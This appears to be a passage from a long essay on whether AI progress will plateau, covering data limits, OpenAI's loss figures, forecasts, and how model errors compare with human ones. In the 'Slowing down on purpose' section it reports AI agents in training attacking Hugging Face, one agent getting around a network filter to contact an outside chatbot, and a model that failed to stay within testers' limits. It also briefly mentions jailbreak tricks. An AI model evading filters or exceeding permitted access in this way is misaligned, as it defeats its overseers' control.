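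That range is still the usual one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, has a section on whether models will run out of data. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on it, puts the projected shortage at 2026 to 2032 and calls it a possible "structural ceiling" on progress. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, an eighth of the stock Epoch AI estimated.

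The formula suggests that any limit set by the supply of text would leave the loss close to its minimum. With 300 trillion tokens, the text term would be 0.036, so unlimited text would lower the loss by only that much. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the data used to fit it, so I wouldn't trust the second digit. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, though further repetition soon stopped helping.

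But the average again hides differences between subjects. Three hundred trillion tokens of general text may include very little about how to run a particular chemical process, and training on that text four times won't add the details nobody wrote down.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. The models lost rare cases first and eventually produced gibberish. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when synthetic text replaced the human text, but not when it was added to the human text.

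Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) is a more encouraging case. About 40% of its training tokens were synthetic, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of that text. Phi-4 nevertheless beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, by 56% to 51%, and on competition maths, by 80% to 75%. On short factual questions it scored 3%, compared with GPT-4o's 39%. This is partly because a small network can't store many facts, but synthetic text is also more useful for practising reasoning than for learning new facts. The reasoning results matter most for the ceiling claim, because they show a student model beating its teacher at the teacher's stronger kind of work. This was presumably possible because Microsoft selected and checked what the teacher model wrote.

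### OpenAI's own loss curve

Outsiders could only guess whether leading developers were still lowering their models' prediction loss until 22 November 2026, when chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published some of OpenAI's figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexity (the logarithm of perplexity), which is the same as prediction loss and can't be less than 0. Several news reports called them perplexity, which would make the numbers impossible. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor as uncertain as it is, so it can't be less than 1.

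| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open maths problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are usual, but if OpenAI used base 2, the perplexities would run from about 2.0 down to 1.6. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company kept out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so the losses can be far below 1.69 without contradicting the DeepMind formula.

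Pachocki argues that loss is the best guide to progress because new abilities keep appearing as it falls. OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting solutions, one after another, to problems its staff had long thought about. He thinks pretraining research could have a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027, but says he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

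The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

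The prediction loss of OpenAI's models leveled off for years while their scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising. This is the clearest evidence available that ability can keep improving while prediction loss stays flat. The loss then started falling again in the year when, by the first estimate, developers would have been short of good text, which counts against the idea that text had run out by 2026.

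The flat stretch may be partly a measurement artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, so a second developer has reached a similar score.

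Pachocki himself also points out that writing out intermediate reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go on this text. He expects the curve to flatten near that limit while ever smaller reductions bring bigger gains in intelligence. That may be true, but then both a falling curve and a flat one would fit his view. As Mowshowitz notes, everything about these models was improving at once, so we can't tell whether lower loss caused the maths results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions a further objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can, for example, be excellent at predicting code that contains bugs.

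### Two years of reported slowdowns

Pachocki's curve makes some earlier reports of a slowdown look more credible than they did at the time. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its sources were employees who had tested Orion, some of whom thought the model wasn't reliably better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

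OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was bigger and far more expensive than GPT-4o, and on a hard school maths competition it scored 37%, compared with GPT-4o's 9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that was already on sale, scored 87%. The sources had been right that pretraining was giving disappointing returns at OpenAI, but AI was not about to level off, because developers had found something else to scale.

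The disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 had a weaker basis. Users had expected GPT-5 to be an improvement as large as the one GPT-4 had brought, and they collected examples of its silly mistakes. Its scores were only moderately better than those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Some early complaints arose because the software that chose which version of the model should answer broke on launch day.

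People were also comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was four months old, rather than with the models of a year or two before. When developers release small improvements every few months, no single release looks impressive. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) reported that the best model's time horizon had roughly quadrupled that year, but that the progress was mostly in coding agents that few people used. OpenAI also found that ordinary ChatGPT users barely noticed improvements, because older models already answered their questions well enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released three or four months after GPT-5, had crossed an invisible line that made many harder coding problems feasible.

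In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible but that LLMs won't get us there, because their main problems are inherent to the technology. Better scores can't easily refute this prediction, since LLMs could improve for years and still never reach AGI.

The latest warning came on 10 November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The evidence, as described in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), is that developers are short of new high-quality data and that computing power for leading models costs too much. The panel of 12, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, expects progress to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

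The panel's forecast was about methods, and it didn't predict a plateau in ability. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel thinks the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. Pachocki's figures, published 12 days later, show pretraining improving faster than it had for years. A shortage of data and money may still be coming, but it had not yet stopped the company that has published the most figures.

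OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* quotes Stanford's finding that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". The evidence includes a rise from 60% to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that many of its tests reject correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score near 100% is partly a reason for doubt.

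### What experts expect, and how they have done

The figure sceptics quote most often comes from a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey is good evidence that academics doubted scaling alone would be enough for AGI, but its wording makes it poor evidence that they expected ability to plateau at human level. A respondent could agree with the majority while expecting LLMs to outperform every mathematician but never to run a hospital, or while expecting AGI in 2030 from one new idea. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which was just becoming important at the time, counts as a current approach.

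The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks more precise questions. In April and May 2026 it surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Under this definition, a single occupation where AI falls short could delay the date by decades, so 2050 is compatible with superhuman performance in most fields much earlier.

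The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that trend holds, models would go from doing a day's work to doing a month's work in about a year and a half, on tasks like METR's.

Both groups have a mixed record. In 2021, forecasters hired by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best model would score about 13% on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems achieved this in July 2025. FRI now thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

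Other forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described.

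Most of the forecasts that were too low were about scores on defined tasks, while most of those that were too high were about replacing people or surpassing them at everything. You would expect this if ability on checkable problems has grown faster than other abilities. But these are a handful of famous examples, and people remember forecasts that failed badly.

### Diminishing returns and AI that speeds up research

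Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmark trends hide diminishing returns. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as having stayed flat while benchmark scores climbed. He gave a general reason to expect this in a 2014 essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. If each improvement in an AI's intelligence is much harder to find than the last, a smarter AI's help with research may only offset the extra difficulty, leaving the rate of progress unchanged.

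The best test of this argument so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that progress there had nearly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, although Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the number is even roughly right, AI's help more than offset the increasing difficulty.

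A weaker form of Naam's argument still holds. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't mean an equally faster company. But even if the true figure was four, the company's progress would only have doubled while individual speed rose fourfold. Something would have limited progress, perhaps harder problems, a shortage of computing power or the time people take to make decisions.

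METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give other companies a road map. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that matters most for a forecast.

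The size of the acceleration surprised even METR's team, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the result several months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had been too optimistic about 2025.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow progress. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October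 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within testers' limits. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

None of these pauses is evidence of a technical limit. OpenAI stopped because its models were too capable for its safeguards, which is close to the opposite of a plateau. On a chart of public models, though, a shelved release and a failed one look the same. A technical plateau should also show up in unreleased models, and Anthropic's were still improving. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October, a period that includes both the pause and chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing states that his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

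A longer slowdown by agreement would be harder to tell apart from a technical one. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based partly on log-perplexity, and not to cross it until they have better ways to monitor what models do. If they kept to it, their loss would level off at the agreed value while investment continued. Observers couldn't distinguish that from a shortage of text by looking at the loss curve alone. The only difference might be in smaller experiments, where methods that use less compute would keep improving.

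Weak demand could also cause a plateau. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, borrows a comparison with aircraft from a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner and the 747 was a side project. Airlines bought the 747, and passengers today fly no faster than they did then. Faster planes were physically possible, but hardly anyone would pay for them. Most ChatGPT users may already find the models capable enough for planning a holiday, but a company that wants AI to do its research has good reason to keep paying for better ones.

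## Error studies: how far models make the mistakes people make

The argument that models need the same supervision as people depends on the assumption that models make the same kinds of mistakes. This could mean that they miss the same questions, give the same wrong answers, or go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose two pupils both get 52 − 38 wrong, perhaps only because it is hard. If both wrote 26, they also gave the same wrong answer. If both got 26 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, their mistakes have the same cause, and their teacher can predict that both will answer 34 to 71 − 45. If one pupil copied the 26 from the other, the teacher has no reason to expect them both to answer 34.

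If a model misses the same questions people miss, a supervisor can guard against its errors with the usual caution about hard cases. If it also gives the same wrong answers, its errors are harder to catch, because the supervisor may believe them too. Long experience of human error can predict what a model will do in an untested situation only if the model's errors have the same causes as people's.

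### Believable conclusions and popular myths

Some of the best evidence that models make human-like mistakes comes from logic problems. For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems, so that no model could have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, one might argue that all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. This is invalid, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students, but people often accept it because the conclusion is obviously true. They are much better at rejecting the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors".

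Both people and models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. Their most common mistake was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Even among problems of the same type, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models. But each problem had only two possible answers, so anyone who missed it gave the same wrong one. We can't tell from this study whether models would also pick people's most common wrong answer from a longer list.

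The effect of belief depended on how hard the task was. When the problem was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", people and models both did well, and their beliefs made no detectable difference to accuracy. The Wason selection task is much harder. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule you have to turn over the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking. Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped the models too, often more than they helped people. The models were also generally more accurate overall.

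Popular myths are a better test of whether models give people's wrong answers. TruthfulQA, published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2021, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. GPT-3, for example, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The researchers had kept many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the test exaggerates how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4 did much better after training on human feedback. This later training stopped the model from repeating many of the myths it had learned in pretraining.

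Mistaken intuitions faded in a similar way. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 trick problems to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. One problem was to work out when a cave was half full of bats, given that their number doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days. The correct answer is day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30.

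| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

On this kind of problem, the smallest and oldest models rarely gave the wrong answer that tempts people, because they could barely parse the question. Larger models could parse it well enough to make that mistake, and made it more often than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 was right more often, and most of its remaining mistakes were of other kinds.

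ChatGPT usually worked through the problem in writing, which accounts for part of the improvement. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% right but now chose the tempting answer 10% of the time. Exposure to similar problems may explain much of the rest. Seven solved examples raised GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on problems like the one about the bats from 12% to 92%. ChatGPT's training may have included more puzzles like these, in which case its success would be weak evidence that it can avoid traps that don't appear in existing puzzles.

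### Cognitive biases in current models

By 2024, when models got classic reasoning problems wrong, they mostly didn't make the mistakes people make. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like biased answers, at 21.7%.

The 2026 results are more mixed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used models as stand-ins for human survey participants and checked whether they reproduced 16 effects found in the real participants. Google's Gemma-4-31B reproduced five, DeepSeek V4-Flash eleven, and the other models six or seven. These counts might overstate how biased the models usually are, since they were standing in for people.

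In one of the 16 experiments, people guess a sequence in which one outcome is more common than the other. If a light is green 70% of the time and red 30%, someone who always guesses green will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green about 70% of the time and are right only 58% of the time. Every model chose the better strategy, compared with 30% of people. All the models except V4-Flash also reversed the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. V4-Flash is newer than the other DeepSeek models in the study, which reproduced only seven effects each, so human-like bias doesn't always fade as models improve.

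*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found reversed biases. It scored each answer as positive if it moved in the direction of the human bias and negative if it moved the other way. The average score was negative for every model, however much reasoning the model was allowed. The exception was anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an estimate towards it. A manager who corrects for the usual human bias would make a reversed one worse.

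Longer reasoning had helped with the trick problems, but in all four model families tested, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. The average difference was 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), which could easily be due to chance. With only 30 items, the test could have missed a small benefit, but a large one looks unlikely.

Models can also make the same mistake as people for a different reason. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in June 2026, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the Wason task, the models beat the human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. On questions about word frequency, they often showed the human bias. The classic version asks whether a letter such as K is more common as the first or third letter of English words. People tend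 to say the first, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. A model processes tokens, which usually contain several letters, so it probably isn't searching its memory that way even if it gives the same answer.

People and models seem to agree about which questions are difficult. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked both to judge how likely one event was, given another. Models reasoned for longer about the questions on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The models' answers were much less human-like. Even when pooled across all the models, they matched people's judgements less well than one group of people's judgements matched another's.

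### Mistakes people wouldn't make

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used what pretraining rewards to predict model mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded a message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, although a person would find them equally tedious to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning"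 when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

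In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It was much better at rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This two-year-old study appears to be the latest replication. A current model can write and run a short program that decodes any shift, so it may do well on the cipher even if it still has the weakness.

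The cipher mistakes and the logic mistakes could both occur because a strong expectation of what usually appears in text overrides what the task requires. The logic mistakes look human because people also expect students to write essays. The cipher mistakes would come from expecting a fluent sentence, and they look bizarre, although a proofreader who misses a dropped word is doing something similar. If the two kinds of mistake do share a source, the same tendency produces familiar mistakes in some tasks and strange ones in others, so there is no general answer to whether models err like people.

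Models were also once much worse than people at applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes puzzles by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. In one, abcd becomes abce, and the solver has to work out what ijkl should become. People and GPT models both solved this easily, but when the researchers shuffled the alphabet, people still did well and the models got worse. This gap has probably narrowed, since GPT-6 Astra can complete many of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

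Models can also make mistakes where people don't expect them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each question by how often people would expect to fail it. Models failed more on questions that people considered harder, but they also failed some very easy ones, and improvement came mainly on the harder questions. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 on medium and hard questions but no better on most of the easy ones, so in most subjects users couldn't pick a level of difficulty at which it was safe to stop checking.

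Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions did this far less, but in many cases they gave a plausible wrong answer instead. None of the 32 models tested was a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples don't show how common the failures were. The finding about easy questions may not hold for the models of 2026.

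Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models err differently from people. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of what someone knows, become more frequent with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They claim that a model's mistakes are spread almost evenly over all subjects, and that the model is just as confident when wrong. For example, a model might understand what makes a product profitable but forget what money is.

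The claim about confidence is well supported, but the one about clustering is too strong. Zhou and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty predict where models fail, though models aren't fully reliable even on questions people rate as easy. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, found that the errors of five current models were concentrated in questions that needed probabilistic reasoning or depended on knowledge that was still changing, which are questions a medical school would also expect its students to struggle with.

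Schneier and Sanders concede that models and people err alike in some ways. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters know that it can change people's answers too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is a joke, also work on people. Other tricks would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters.

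### Why models invent facts

Models sometimes make up dates, quotations or court cases, an error researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They explain this by comparing writing with checking. A model that wrote only true statements could also serve as a lie detector, because any statement it considered reasonably probable would be true. So if a model can't tell true statements from plausible false ones, it can't avoid writing false ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of each, and the model sorts them by how probable it finds them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

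$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

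Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Alan Turing devised a method that gives a good estimate of the proportion it has never seen, using the proportion that appear just once in the training text. If you record birds for a month and a fifth of your sightings are of species you saw only once, the next bird has roughly a one in five chance of being a species you haven't yet recorded. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which would lower the minimum to 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

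The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true, so models can make mistakes even without human mistakes to copy. The simplest version of the premise about human-like error doesn't account for this. For example, the model has learned that people who mention a birthday nearly always give a date, so it gives one too, even when it hasn't learned the right date.

Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points:

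| Model's chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary marking | Expected score, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary marking, a model that always bluffs will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, so this mistake may have the same cause in people and models. But people also learn outside school that making up facts, such as someone's birthday, is embarrassing.

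Invented facts are therefore avoidable in principle. A program that answered questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. To abstain well, a general model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so, which suggests that developers are losing some of the information the model already had. But abstaining when unsure can't stop a model from repeating a popular myth to which it assigns a 95% probability of being true. The paper puts much of the blame on benchmarks, but three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a developer can penalise overconfident guesses in its own training without waiting for leaderboards to change.

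### Mistakes that models share with each other

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On the first leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

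Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones will reduce mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably be identical.

Random choice is a low standard, though. If a question has one tempting wrong option, two people who miss it will probably both choose that option, and Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Faulty answer keys could also produce some of the agreement. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with better models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. On one of these, every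 model chose the same option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Someone should check the key for those seven before concluding anything about the models.

Later work on specialist subjects finds even more agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting among human sources fails in the same way when they share a misconception. The five models in the medical genetics study also made identical errors on the hardest questions, which could come from overlapping training text or from something about the questions.

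Mistakes that models share also matter outside tests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers had chosen at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When models chose, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them. But if one model underrates an applicant, the applicant can't count on another employer's model to correct the mistake.

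### What gets past a reviewer

The number of mistakes that reach a customer depends on how many the model makes and how many the reviewer catches. If a model makes a mistake in 5% of documents, a reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 1% of documents wrong, while one who catches 40% leaves 3%. A model that makes fewer mistakes can produce a worse result if its mistakes are so plausible that the reviewer misses more of them. With an error rate of 2% and a reviewer who catches only 40% of the mistakes, 1.2% of documents will be wrong, more than the 1% in the first case.

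Human-like mistakes are the ones a reviewer is most likely to share. An editor who believes that coughing can stop a heart attack won't correct a model that repeats the claim. But Schneier and Sanders point out that institutions built checks such as double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal to catch such mistakes.

Strange mistakes are harder to plan for. An accountancy firm might send only the most complicated fifth of its tax returns to a reviewer, who catches 80% of the mistakes in them. If staff make mistakes in 5% of all returns, and four-fifths of the returns with mistakes are complicated ones, 1.8% of all returns go out wrong. If a model has the same error rate but its mistakes are spread evenly across all returns, 4.2% go out wrong, because most of the mistakes are in simple returns that nobody checks.

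Some strange mistakes, such as a claim that cabbages eat goats, are easy to spot. It is harder to notice an invented birthday or the error in GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse, which reads well unless you decode the message yourself. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct and found that they often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could see were hard. The only exceptions were simple additions and many of the anagrams, because those answers are quick to check. How easily a reviewer can verify an answer may therefore matter more than whether the mistake is one a person would make.

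A second reviewer helps only if she catches mistakes the first one missed. If the first catches 80% of mistakes, the 5% error rate falls to 1%. A second who independently catches 80% would reduce it to 0.2%, but one who misses everything the first missed would leave it at 1%. A company that uses one model to check another is closer to the latter case than it might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate weaker models when grading them, because they mark a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. A human reviewer with different blind spots may catch more of the remaining mistakes than a model with a higher test score.

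Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that people would never put up with. This should expose a birthday the model made up, since the date will probably change each time, but not a popular myth.

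## Reliability tests: whether dependability has risen with ability

A reviewer usually sees a finished document, but an agent may have taken hundreds of steps to produce it. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
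| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take on a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Like LeCun's argument about long answers, this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. But agents fix some mistakes, for example when a program they wrote crashes, so success on long jobs depends on correcting errors as well as avoiding them.

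### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in a skilled person's working time. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

which makes h a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

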